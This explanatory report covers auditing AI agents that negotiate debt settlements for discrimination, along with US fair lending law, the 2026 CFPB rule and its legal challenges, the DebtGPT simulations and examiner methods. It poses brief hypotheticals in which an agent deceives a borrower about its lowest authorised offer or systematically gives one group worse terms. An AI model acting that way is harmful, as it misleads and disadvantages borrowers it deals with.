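# Auditing AI agents that negotiate credit and debt for disparate impact

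## Fair lending law and AI agents that bargain

Fair lending law in the United States forbids lenders to treat borrowers worse because of traits such as race, sex, national origin or age. Bank examiners and courts have long enforced it by comparing similar borrowers and measuring gaps between groups. These comparisons work best when a lender's terms come from a fixed source, such as a rate sheet, a credit score or a written policy. But lenders and debt collectors have begun to use AI agents that talk with people who have fallen behind on a loan and negotiate how much they will repay, and by when. It is unclear whether the old comparisons can still reveal discrimination when the terms come from a conversation. The answer depends on both the wording of the law and how the agents work.

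### Whom the law covers

The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which Regulation B implements. The Federal Reserve first wrote Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which examines large lenders, took it over in 2011. ECOA bars creditors from discriminating "in any aspect of a credit transaction" (Federal Register, *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, 2011).

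A *prohibited basis* is a fact about a borrower that a lender may not use against them. The prohibited bases are race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age (for anyone with the capacity to sign a contract), income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act, which includes several consumer statutes.

Public assistance and the exercise of consumer credit rights both come up naturally when people talk about debt. A collector who asks how a borrower is getting by may well hear about unemployment benefits, food stamps or Social Security. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, the official commentary on Regulation B's definitions, counts all of these as public assistance. According to a legal summary on LexBlog, the Consumer Credit Protection Act includes the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, so a borrower who invokes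 that statute against a collector is exercising a protected right during the negotiation. A lender can leave these subjects off an application form, but they are hard to avoid in a conversation about hardship.

Regulation B covers debt collection as well as lending. It defines an "applicant" as anyone who has requested or received credit, so a person three months behind on a credit card is still an applicant. The CFPB defines a credit transaction as "every aspect of an applicant's dealings with a creditor" over a new application or an existing loan, and lists collection procedures as an example. The CFPB applies the rules to all methods of evaluating credit, so they cover evaluations by machines as well as by people.

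The creditor and the collector are not always the same firm. Under fair lending law, a creditor is anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms, and this includes a firm that buys a debt and does the same. A collector is whoever pursues payment. Most US collection agencies act for the creditor and take a fee or a percentage, while others buy portfolios of debt at a discount, according to the market-research firm IBISWorld (2025). A lender that runs its own AI agent is clearly a creditor. An agency whose software only reads out the lender's offer may fall outside the definition. An agency whose software sets the size and number of payments looks much more like a party that sets terms, though the definition leaves room for argument.

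*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a prohibited basis, openly or through a proxy, as when a lender tells its agent to hold out longer against women. *Disparate impact* means a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. If an agent gives a discount to anyone who asks, for example, a group that asks less often will pay more and could complain of disparate impact. Courts have weighed such complaints in three steps. But under an April 2026 rule in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, ECOA does not recognize them at all. Litigation to vacate that rule was pending when the National Consumer Law Center published *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

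### How an agent arrives at an offer

An *adaptive negotiating agent* is an AI system that talks with a borrower over several turns and bases its offers partly on what the borrower says. *Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in unusual detail. Zhejiang University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group introduced the agent, DebtGPT, in July 2026. It has operated only in simulation, and American law does not govern it, but a US lender building such an agent would face the same design choices.

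In the tests, the collector agent's instructions contain the debtor's name, age, gender, amount owed and days overdue, but the agent has to ask about assets and income. Age and sex are both prohibited bases under US fair lending law. Even a statistically validated credit score may use age only under certain conditions, and it may not use sex at all. An American lender that copied these instructions would invite a disparate treatment claim even before the agent made its first call.

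Yang and colleagues also limit what the agent may accept. They let it bargain over four terms and tell it where to aim within each range.

| Term | Allowed range | What the instructions favor |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on the debt | 0% to 30%, in steps of 5 points | Usually 0%, more only in extreme hardship |
| Share to pay up front | 5% to 50% | At least 25% |
| Time to make that payment | 1 to 14 days | Within 7 days |
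| Months to pay off the rest | 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 or 24 | The shorter, the better |

The ranges are hard numbers. "Extreme hardship" is not, and the model has to judge it from the talk.

At each turn, the agent produces its private reasoning, one of nine strategies (such as asking about finances, calming the debtor or warning of legal consequences), a formal move such as asking or accepting, and the message the debtor will read. The debtor answers, and the whole exchange so far becomes the input to the next turn. Yang and colleagues write this as a policy π(a | s), the probability that the agent makes move a after dialogue s. Two people with identical accounts will have different dialogues by the second or third turn, so the agent may make them different offers.

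In one example, a simulated debtor, Leo, is unemployed and asks for a 10% discount with 20% up front. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, grants the 10% at once. After Leo pushes back, they settle on a 20% discount, 15% up front and 12 months to pay. With the same debtor, DebtGPT refuses any discount and proposes 25% within a week and the rest over six months. After Leo objects, it agrees to 20% within two weeks and 12 months to pay, still with no discount.

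The two differ in their training. Yang and colleagues used a language model to extract a *persona* from each of 1,000 real conversations between collectors and debtors at a financial technology company. Each persona is a profile of the debtor's background, personality, grasp of law and money, and life story. They used this material to build DebtBench, a set of 11,000 synthetic personas, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. A second model plays the debtor according to the persona, so the agent can practice without contacting a real borrower.

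The practice runs in stages. At a given point in a dialogue the agent drafts several replies. A language model acting as judge scores them for respect, transparency and feasibility, twice, with the order reversed the second time to cancel any preference for whichever reply comes first. The best drafts go forward, and the simulator plays each one out to the end of the conversation. The finished dialogue τ then earns a reward:

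R(τ) = w₁ · (quality of the agreement for the creditor) + w₂ · (quality of the interaction for the debtor)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. The creditor's part is a function of the four agreed terms. The debtor's part is another model's rating of empathy, respect, transparency and communication. Training then shifts the agent toward the replies that led to higher rewards.

The debtor's half of the reward measures how the conversation felt rather than how much the debtor paid, although the judge does ask whether the debtor could afford the plan. Both halves score each conversation separately, so an agent could earn a high reward on every call while systematically giving better terms to some groups of borrowers. By the field's standards this is not an oversight, since the aim was to build a capable collector, but it means that any equal treatment would be accidental.

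Small changes in training can substantially change the terms an agent agrees to. Yang and colleagues report a success rate (the share of dialogues that end in agreement) and a collection rate (the share of all debt preserved after discounts, with failed negotiations counted as zero). Dividing the collection rate by the success rate gives the average share of debt preserved in completed deals. For DebtGPT, this is 79.54 / 84.10, or about 95%, which means an average discount of 5.4%. The untrained Qwen3-8B's average discount was 5.2%. DebtGPT's higher collection rate therefore came from closing more deals, not from smaller discounts, and Leo's case is not typical. A version trained on the judge's scores alone, without simulating the rest of the conversation, gave an average discount of about 15%.

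### Who gets the better deal

Yang and colleagues do not test whether the agent treats demographic groups alike. They sort the simulated debtors into four types by behavior and average the results over the models they tried as collectors.

| Debtor type | Share of debtors | Success rate | Average discount when a deal closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 38% | 52.8% | 6.2% |
| Avoidant | 31% | 65.1% | 3.6% |
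| Helpless | 25% | 80.4% | 4.2% |
| Cooperative | 6% | 86.1% | 3.1% |

The last column is again their collection rate divided by their success rate. Debtors who fight are far more likely to end up without a deal, but those who reach one get about twice the discount that cooperative debtors get. At least in simulation, how debtors speak is associated with the terms they get. If manner of speaking differs on average between groups, terms will tend to differ between groups too, which a table of behavior types cannot show.

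The simulation's personas come from a single company in China. Twenty raters with finance experience scored its dialogues around 4 out of 5 for realism, but their agreement was only fair to moderate. If the simulator is wrong about how some kind of borrower bargains, the agent learns the wrong way to respond to that borrower.

An earlier study has the same gap. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, created 975 synthetic debt records and had 14 language models negotiate the same four terms against a simulated debtor. Two finance professionals did the same task for comparison. The models conceded more, preserving 87% to 96% of the debt, while the humans preserved 98.5%. The humans recovered the first quarter of the debt in about 17 days on average, and the models took between 21 and 51. Because the human baseline is only two people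 and the models date from 2025 or earlier, the size of these differences is a poor guide to later systems. The two studies also share authors and Ant Group's backing, so they are not fully independent confirmation of each other.

Wang and colleagues, too, put the debtor's age and sex into the collector's instructions, and they sampled their records to match the real distribution by sex. They had the data to compare men and women, but their results compare only models and training methods. An agent could give women worse terms throughout both benchmarks and still get the same scores.

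### What real calls have shown

The best evidence from real borrowers concerns a much simpler system. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a large Chinese online lender that has used AI callers since 2018. The caller has a synthetic voice that borrowers easily recognize as not human. It states the overdue amount, usually asks for payment within two hours, and sorts the borrower's answer into one of seven categories, each with a scripted reply. It gives borrowers who ask for more time until the end of the day at most, and it does not bargain over the balance.

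Two features of the company's routine let Choi and colleagues isolate the effect of the caller. First, nearly all repeat late debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal outstanding stay with AI callers permanently, while larger ones go to humans by the sixth day. Borrowers just below and just above this cutoff are otherwise much alike, so a jump in repayment there reflects who was calling. Second, the company runs an experiment. Each month it randomly selects a tenth of the larger debts from borrowers who are late for the second time, assigns half of them to AI callers through day five and then to humans, and assigns the other half to humans throughout.

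AI callers collected less than human callers in both comparisons. Choi and colleagues measure repayments as a share of the overdue amount, with later payments discounted at 24% a year. At the 300-yuan cutoff, the shortfall reached 9 percentage points after a month and was still about 5 points after a year. In the random experiment, it grew to 12 points by day five, shrank to 2 points by day ten after humans had taken over, and was still 0.7 points a year later. On the first answered call, borrowers were 21 points less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human. Borrowers who started with the AI caller were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next installment.

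For a fair lending auditor, these results matter first because assigning some borrowers to AI callers and others to people can by itself produce different outcomes. Borrowers who pay less to an AI caller are not necessarily better off, since unpaid installments bring late fees and, after 90 days, a report to credit agencies. Choi and colleagues find that the shortfall in payments varies with credit score and loan size. Their data also include age, gender and education, which they use to confirm that the groups being compared are similar. In 0.4% of calls, the conversation failed because the AI could not understand the borrower, and strong accents were among the causes. That share is small, but accent is correlated with national origin.

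It is doubtful how far any of this applies to agents that bargain, because a modern language model, unlike a system with seven canned replies, can trade a discount for a faster payment. In both the Chinese results and the simulations, machines were softer collectors than people on average, but that average does not show whether they were equally soft on every group.

In the United States, 26% of adults with a credit record had a debt in collections in 2022, according to a figure Choi and colleagues cite. Information on which AI systems lenders use is patchy and comes mostly from the industry. PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026) reports that AI is starting to handle parts of loan workouts, in which lender and borrower rearrange late payments. Borrowers use it to ask for more time or smaller payments, and staff review cases where the terms are still too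 high for the borrower. Kaplan Collection Agency's *How AI Is Transforming Debt Collection*, which draws partly on a TransUnion survey of more than 200 collection professionals, reports that the share of firms finding it very hard to hire fell from 62% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, and credits this partly to AI taking over routine work. Yet a 2026 survey by the vendor Tratta found that fewer than 7% of organizations used advanced models or controlled testing to make decisions, while most relied on staff or fixed rules.

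These sources suggest that firms used AI to talk with borrowers before they used it to set prices. There appears to be no public count of US firms whose agents set the settlement amount themselves. Even without one, Colorado's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

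### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a US lender has 2,000 late accounts of $4,000 each. It lets an adaptive negotiating agent settle each one for 40% to 80% of the balance ($1,600 to $3,200). The *settlement percentage* is the share of the balance that a borrower pays to close the debt, so a higher percentage is worse for the borrower. The agent settles every account. Half the borrowers belong to group A and half to group B, and the groups differ in a prohibited basis.

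| Group | Borrowers | Average settlement percentage | Average payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 55% | $2,200 | $2,200,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 61% | $2,440 | $2,440,000 |

The gap is 6 percentage points, or $240 a person, and it costs group B $240,000 in all. The example is deliberately simple. All balances are equal, so the size of the debt cannot explain the gap, and every account is settled, so there are no failed negotiations to account for. On DebtBench, by contrast, about a third of the simulated dialogues ended without a deal. Every settlement in the example is also within the range the lender authorized, so all 2,000 would pass a check against the agent's own limits. The two averages don't show why the gap exists. Group B's borrowers may have had more income to pay from, or may have asked for less, or the agent may have yielded less readily to the same request.

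## Disparate impact as a legal claim, and who can still bring it

In the running example, group B's borrowers each pay $240 more than group A's. That gap alone does not establish a legal claim. In a disparate impact case, a court asks in turn what caused the gap, whether the lender had a good reason for it, and whether the lender could have avoided it. The CFPB no longer accepts disparate impact claims under ECOA, so whether the claim is available now depends largely on who is suing and under which law.

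### The three steps

The test comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that neutral job requirements could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on job discrimination, if they kept out Black workers without good reason. Congress wrote the burdens of proof for such cases into Title VII in 1991. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that courts and regulators applied to lending.

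The plaintiff, who may be a borrower or a government agency, must first show that a neutral practice caused a worse result for a protected group. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. If the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a *less discriminatory alternative* would serve the same need with a smaller gap between groups. The plaintiff does not have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate.

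American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* mentions a familiar example, the minimum loan size. A lender that refuses to write small mortgages may shut out minority neighborhoods where houses are cheap. The lender might answer that a small loan costs as much to process as a large one. The plaintiff might reply that a modest fee would cover the cost and exclude fewer people.

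Suppose the agent in the running example gives discounts only to borrowers who ask, and group B asks less often. The plaintiff would have to show that this policy, and not something else about the borrowers, produced the gap of 6 percentage points. When an agent bargains, it may be hard even to identify the practice. The lender could answer that the policy recovers more from people who can afford to pay. The plaintiff could reply that offering everyone a flat 58% would bring in the same $4.64 million with no gap, if everyone accepted.

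The required size of the gap is less settled than the order of the steps. Gillis and colleagues report that courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show that a gap is practically as well as statistically significant. For loan approvals, some commentators look for an adverse impact ratio (the approval rate of the worse-off group divided by that of the other) below 0.90. A settlement has no approval rate, so an auditor has to choose a substitute, and the choice can decide the result. Group B had 39% of its debt forgiven and group A had 45%, a ratio of 0.87. If the auditor instead compares the shares the groups paid, 55% for group A and 61% for group B, the ratio is just over 0.90.

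### Telling impact from treatment

Disparate treatment is easy to recognize when the lender has a written policy, but much harder when an agent improvises. Three cases illustrate the difficulty.

A retiree tells the agent that she lives on Social Security. The agent refuses her a discount because a collector can count on a government check every month. Nobody at the lender wrote a rule about benefits, but the agent has held the source of her income against her, which looks like disparate treatment. If the agent had considered only the amount of her income, it might have made her the same offer, but the practice would be neutral, and a gap between people on benefits and everyone else would be a matter of disparate impact.

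The policy of giving discounts only to those who ask is neutral on its face. If the lender learns that women ask less often and keeps the policy in order to collect more from them, it is discriminating on purpose, which is disparate treatment. If it knows about the gap but keeps the policy simply because it is profitable, a claim against it would probably be for disparate impact only, because courts generally distinguish between intending a harm and tolerating it.

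The hardest case is a neutral rule that the agent applies unevenly. For example, a lender may allow discounts for "extreme hardship", and when two borrowers describe the same hardship, the agent may accept only the account written in English closer to its training data. If a human loan officer made a pattern of such decisions, a court could infer a biased motive. An industry commenter told the CFPB that a lender who applies a neutral policy inconsistently on a prohibited basis would still be liable for disparate treatment. It is unclear how that applies to software, which is hard to describe as having motives, or to a lender that does not know about the pattern. Before 2026, a plaintiff could also plead disparate impact and let the court decide which label fit. Under the CFPB's new rule, the plaintiff has an ECOA claim only if the conduct counts as disparate treatment.

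### Whether ECOA allows the claim

ECOA does not mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute covers it. The argument begins with the phrase "on the basis of", which the statute puts before race, sex, age and most of the other prohibited traits. The CFPB's 2026 final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, makes the fullest case that this phrase covers only intentional discrimination.

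The CFPB starts from how the Supreme Court has read other statutes. Title VII forbids employers to "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act contains the same phrase. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home on similar grounds. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, giving central importance to this phrase because it refers to the consequences of an action and not just to a state of mind. ECOA contains no such phrase. The age discrimination statute also has a provision that, like ECOA, simply forbids discrimination, and Justices on both sides of *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) agreed that this provision does not support disparate impact claims.

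Opponents of the rule answer that "on the basis of" is itself language about effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, relies on a passage in *Griggs* condemning barriers that "discriminate on the basis of racial or other impermissible classification". Congress passed ECOA three years after *Griggs* and, on this account, chose the phrase knowing what the Court had meant by it. The argument is weaker than it looks because the phrase is the Court's own, while the Title VII provision it was interpreting uses "because of". The CFPB adds that the opinion uses the two phrases without any apparent distinction.

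The opponents have a better argument based on section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. It forbids lenders to discriminate in making home loans available, or in their terms, "because of" race and other traits. It has no "otherwise" phrase and reads much like ECOA, yet the Court held in 2015 that it too allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that the context is different because Congress added an exemption to section 805 for appraisers who consider factors other than the prohibited ones, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, let a lender ask about marital status for certain purposes or use age in a sound scoring system. Those acts would otherwise be disparate treatment, so the exemptions do not imply that ECOA allows disparate impact claims.

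The strength of this answer depends on what the Court meant in 2015. It said that statutes "must" allow disparate impact claims when their text refers to consequences and that reading fits their purpose, but it did not say that only those statutes allow them. The CFPB treats the lack of such language as close to decisive unless something else in the text points the other way. Its opponents weigh it alongside the statute's purpose and history.

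The two sides also disagree about ECOA's punitive damages clause, which requires courts to consider how far the creditor's failure to comply was intentional. Some commenters took this to mean that a creditor can violate the statute unintentionally. The CFPB reads the clause as referring to degrees of intent, from recklessness to deliberate purpose. The wording doesn't require either reading. ECOA also requires lenders to send notices when they turn people down, and a lender can forget a notice by accident, so the clause could still separate intentional from accidental violations even if discrimination always required intent.

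The history supports the opponents. According to a commenter on the rule, a witness at a hearing on the 1974 bill warned that defining "discriminate" as making an "invidious distinction" might be read to require intent, and the subcommittee dropped the definition. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments described courts and agencies as "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. In 1977, the Federal Reserve relied on that history when it wrote into Regulation B that Congress had intended an "effects test", the older name for disparate impact. In 1994, the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies endorsed the same view. Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination but passed neither.

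The CFPB objects that committee reports are not law and that the Federal Reserve relied on them alone, without examining the statute's words. Some commenters added that the 1976 reports came two years after Congress chose those words. This point is weaker than the others because, as the CFPB itself recounts, Congress reenacted all of ECOA in 1976. On the failed bills, the CFPB cites a Supreme Court decision in which the Court warned against treating Congress's inaction as approval.

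Lower courts have not settled the matter either. The Ninth Circuit accepted disparate impact under ECOA in 1982, in a case about a widow whose credit card was cancelled when her husband died. The Fifth Circuit did so in 1987, though the Supreme Court vacated that judgment on other grounds. The Sixth and D.C. Circuits have assumed, without deciding, that the claim exists. None of these courts analyzed the statute's wording closely. By contrast, when Congress amended the Fair Housing Act, all nine appeals courts that had considered disparate impact under that statute had accepted it, and the Supreme Court gave weight to their agreement. No appeals court has clearly ruled out disparate impact under ECOA, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's guide for lenders.

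The CFPB also raises a constitutional worry that the threat of liability pushes lenders to monitor their results by race and adjust them, which may itself be discrimination. This worry applies to some remedies more than others. If the lender in the running example told its agent to concede 6 points more to anyone in group B, that would be disparate treatment. If it offered all borrowers the same discount without waiting for them to ask, it would be changing a rule for everyone. Opponents of the rule complained that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders using prohibited traits to avoid liability.

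The CFPB probably has the better argument from the text, although section 805 is awkward for it. Its opponents have the better argument from history. The current Supreme Court gives priority to text, which is why a former CFPB fair lending official told American Banker that the agency's case was strong. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog for the industry, the Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

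### The 2026 rule and the suits against it

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed to change Regulation B that November. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July.

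The CFPB replaced the 1977 sentence about the effects test with one saying that ECOA does not provide for such a test. It also deleted the official comment on the lender's business need and less disparate alternatives. If a court now accepts a disparate impact claim under ECOA, it will have to take the details of the test from employment or housing law. The rule still allows disparate treatment claims, including some about neutral criteria that lenders use as stand-ins for protected traits.

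Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating their borrowers' race or ethnicity to check their own results. The agency declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Husch Blackwell nonetheless reads the rule as a signal that such checks may continue and advises lenders to keep doing them.

The rule binds the CFPB more firmly than it binds judges, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to agencies on what ambiguous statutes mean. A borrower can therefore still sue a lender for disparate impact under ECOA and ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) advises consumer attorneys that they would have to win that point first. For the same reason, the Federal Reserve's 1977 interpretation cannot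 settle the matter in borrowers' favor, though its age and consistency may still persuade a judge.

Four organizations filed the first lawsuit, *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*, in the federal court for the District of Columbia on 27 May 2026. Two are nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy. The other two, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair lending analysis to lenders and say they have lost work because of the rule. SolasAI makes software that looks for bias in credit models, so the case will help determine whether there is a market for the kind of audit an AI negotiating agent would need.

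Besides their argument about the statute, the National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-plaintiffs contend that the CFPB allowed too little time for comment, failed to weigh costs and benefits properly, and acted under a director with no lawful authority. A court could strike down the rule on procedural grounds alone, which would bring back the old regulation without settling what ECOA means.

The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have operated under it since July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that Judge Beryl Howell's schedule for written arguments runs until 12 January 2027. A ruling on the merits is unlikely before then, and whoever loses will probably appeal.

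The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on 29 October 2026, in the federal court for Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as widening the legal battle. Appeals from the two courts go to different circuits, which could issue conflicting rulings and so make Supreme Court review more likely.

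Lenders could also face lawsuits from a future administration. American Banker reports that many will keep their compliance programs because they can be sued over a violation for five years. A conversation between an agent and a borrower in December 2026 could therefore become evidence in a case filed in late 2031.

### Home loans, bank examiners and the states

The Fair Housing Act is the strongest remaining federal basis for a disparate impact claim. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but the Supreme Court recognized the claim under the Act in 2015, so it does not depend on the regulation. The Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home and loans secured by one, so it may apply to an agent that renegotiates late mortgages. A plaintiff might first have to persuade a court that reworking an existing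 loan counts as setting the "terms or conditions" of a real-estate transaction.

The Act does not apply to most of the debts that collection agents handle, such as credit cards and car loans. Unlike ECOA, it covers disability and family status but not age, income from public assistance or the exercise of consumer credit rights. An older borrower who gets a worse mortgage workout than a younger one could not use it to claim age discrimination.

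The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also removed disparate impact from its fair lending handbook in July 2025 and told its examiners to stop looking for it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the CFPB's rule as one of a series of steps the administration has taken to curb fair lending supervision. Examiners can still compare individual borrowers' files, because that method tests for disparate treatment rather than disparate impact. Husch Blackwell notes that the bank regulators' examination procedures do not depend on Regulation B.

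States have their own laws, which the CFPB has no authority over. A lawyer quoted in American Banker names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states whose laws recognize disparate impact claims in lending. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has at least one statute against credit discrimination, though not all of these statutes allow claims based on effects.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, over allegations that its AI underwriting had disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The case concerned who got loans and on what terms, not bargaining, but it shows that a state will apply effects-based claims to automated credit decisions. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, while federal agencies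 were moving away from disparate impact.

NCLC counts seven credit discrimination statutes in California, and plaintiffs have to choose carefully among them. The Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state's best-known ban on discrimination by businesses, generally requires proof of intent. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. A lender that runs one agent nationwide could therefore face a disparate impact claim over a credit card settlement in one state but little risk from the same settlement in another.

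### Unfair practices as another route

Some regulators and scholars have proposed using consumer protection law to address the same harms. Federal law bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and it also bans abusive ones for financial products. Gillis and colleagues compare the ban on unfairness with disparate impact, piece by piece. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This definition does not mention groups or intent.

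The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought the first case of this kind against Passport, a group of car dealerships that it accused of charging Black and Latino buyers more. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the FTC's statute is not an antidiscrimination law. The CFPB announced in March 2022 that it would use its own ban on unfair practices in the same way, and it added this policy to its examination manual. A federal court struck down that part of the manual in 2023, and the CFPB dropped its appeal in 2025.

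Gillis and colleagues compared the two tests by training hundreds of prediction models on public data about income, German credit risk and Boston mortgages. They compared each model's accuracy with the difference in favorable predictions between groups. In one illustration, they suppose that disparate impact begins at a 10-point difference between men and women and unfairness at 15 points. The most accurate German credit model then fails the disparate impact test but passes the unfairness test. These thresholds are illustrative and don't come from any court. The paper also notes that a model could pass the disparate impact test and fail the unfairness test, since a small gap between groups might still injure a few people badly.

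Their models make one prediction per person and do not bargain. Bargaining makes it harder to decide whether an injury was reasonably avoidable. A borrower cannot negotiate with a credit score, and the CFPB used to maintain in its manual that consumers cannot reasonably avoid discrimination. But a lender with a negotiating agent could argue that anyone who paid 61% was free to ask for 55%. The answer would be that borrowers cannot see what others were offered, so they cannot know that a better deal was available. Comparing benefits with injuries may favor the borrower, because the extra $240,000 the lender collects from group B counts as a benefit only if it helps consumers or competition.

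Claims of deception or abuse may fit a bargaining agent better than claims of unfairness. If an agent tells a borrower that 61% is the lowest it can go when the lender has authorized 40%, the statement may well be deceptive, regardless of the borrower's group. A practice is abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of people who do not understand a product's terms or cannot protect their own interests, which could describe how an agent treats confused or desperate borrowers. But these claims concern what the agent did to each borrower, so they might not cover an agent that is honest with everyone and still gives one group worse terms.

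Every state has its own version of the ban on unfair practices, and most let both consumers and attorneys general sue. But seven states exempt most lenders, and Mississippi restricts private suits so heavily that scholars consider the right to bring them nearly repealed. Mississippi also has no credit discrimination statute, so a borrower there with credit card debt has to rely mostly on federal law.

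### Who can bring which claim

The table gives the position in December 2026, with the suits against the CFPB's rule undecided.

| Claim | Who can bring it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment under ECOA | Borrowers, the CFPB, bank regulators and the Justice Department | Proving intent when an agent sets the terms |
| Disparate impact under ECOA | Borrowers; the CFPB has ruled it out | A court would have to reject the CFPB's reading |
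| Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | Borrowers and fair housing groups; federal agencies could, but current policy is against it | Covers home-related loans only, and not age |
| Disparate impact under state law | State attorneys general and civil rights agencies; borrowers in some states | Some state statutes require intent |
| Unfair, deceptive or abusive practices under federal law | The FTC and the CFPB | Doubtful whether unfairness covers discrimination |
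| Unfair or deceptive practices under state law | State attorneys general, and consumers in most states | Seven states exempt most lenders |

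## How examiners compare borrowers and measure gaps

Few lenders put a discriminatory policy in writing, so federal bank examiners look for disparate treatment mainly by comparing borrowers across groups and checking for differences in treatment that legitimate factors do not fully explain. Examiners do not have to show prejudice or a conscious intention to discriminate, according to *Fair Lending* (2023), the examination handbook of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A lender that uses an AI agent could therefore have to answer for an unexplained difference in the agent's offers.

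The standard method comes from the 2009 *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, issued by the OCC, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which has since closed.

Examiners still use most of the method. The OCC kept it in its handbook when it removed disparate impact. *FDIC removes disparate impact from exam manual* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that the FDIC will now evaluate discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment". According to a letter to the agencies on the Senate Banking Committee's website, the NCUA made the same change in September 2025 and told its examiners to stop asking credit unions for their internal disparate impact analyses. The CFPB (2026) is "temporarily adopting" the 2009 procedures for its own examinations.

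The CFPB also runs shorter baseline reviews to decide where to look more closely. It revised them on 23 July 2026, two days after its new rule took effect. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, reports that the CFPB removed disparate impact from the reviews but kept their five modules. The CFPB (2026) devotes one module to loan servicing and another to models, so examiners could review a debt-negotiating agent under both.

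These deletions probably changed examination routines less than it seems. Even in 2009, the agencies gave guidance for examiners who happened to come across disparate impact, but did not ask them to plan their work around it.

### Choosing what to examine

No team can check every loan for every kind of discrimination, so examiners begin by listing possible *focal points*. A focal point combines a loan product, a market, a decision-making office, a period, a protected group and a *control group* to compare it with. For the lender in the running example, one focal point would be the agent's settlements over the past twelve months, with group A as the control for group B.

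Examiners choose among focal points mainly by risk, and the 2009 procedures list warning signs such as vague or subjective criteria, broad discretion over prices, and pay that rewards staff for charging more. The lender in the example lets its agent settle anywhere between 40% and 80%. If it also trained the agent the way Yang and colleagues trained DebtGPT, it rewarded the agent for terms that favor the creditor. An examiner would have good reason to look closely at a human loan officer with that much freedom and that incentive. The OCC also lists loan servicing and loss mitigation (help for borrowers who fall behind) among its areas of fair lending risk, and it holds a bank responsible for complying with the law even when an outside firm does the work.

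If an office turned down fewer than five applicants from racial or ethnic minorities, examiners should not review its denials for racial discrimination and should look at something else, such as pricing. They can still pursue a striking pattern in a small group. The agencies give the example of 19 men who nearly all got low rates and four women who nearly all got high ones. Outside mortgages, lenders seldom record race, so examiners may have to infer it from surnames, though this method has problems.

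Examiners normally review each decision-making office separately, because two offices may apply the same policy differently. A single agent that talks to every borrower resembles one very large office, which gives examiners far more cases to compare. But they may group borrowers only from a period when the lender's practice stayed the same, and a lender can change an agent's instructions overnight.

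### Comparing files

In a *comparative file review*, examiners read individual borrowers' files side by side. The agencies set a range for how many files to review, and examiners can stay near the low end if the lender has a strong compliance program. These are the ranges for lenders with the most files to choose from.

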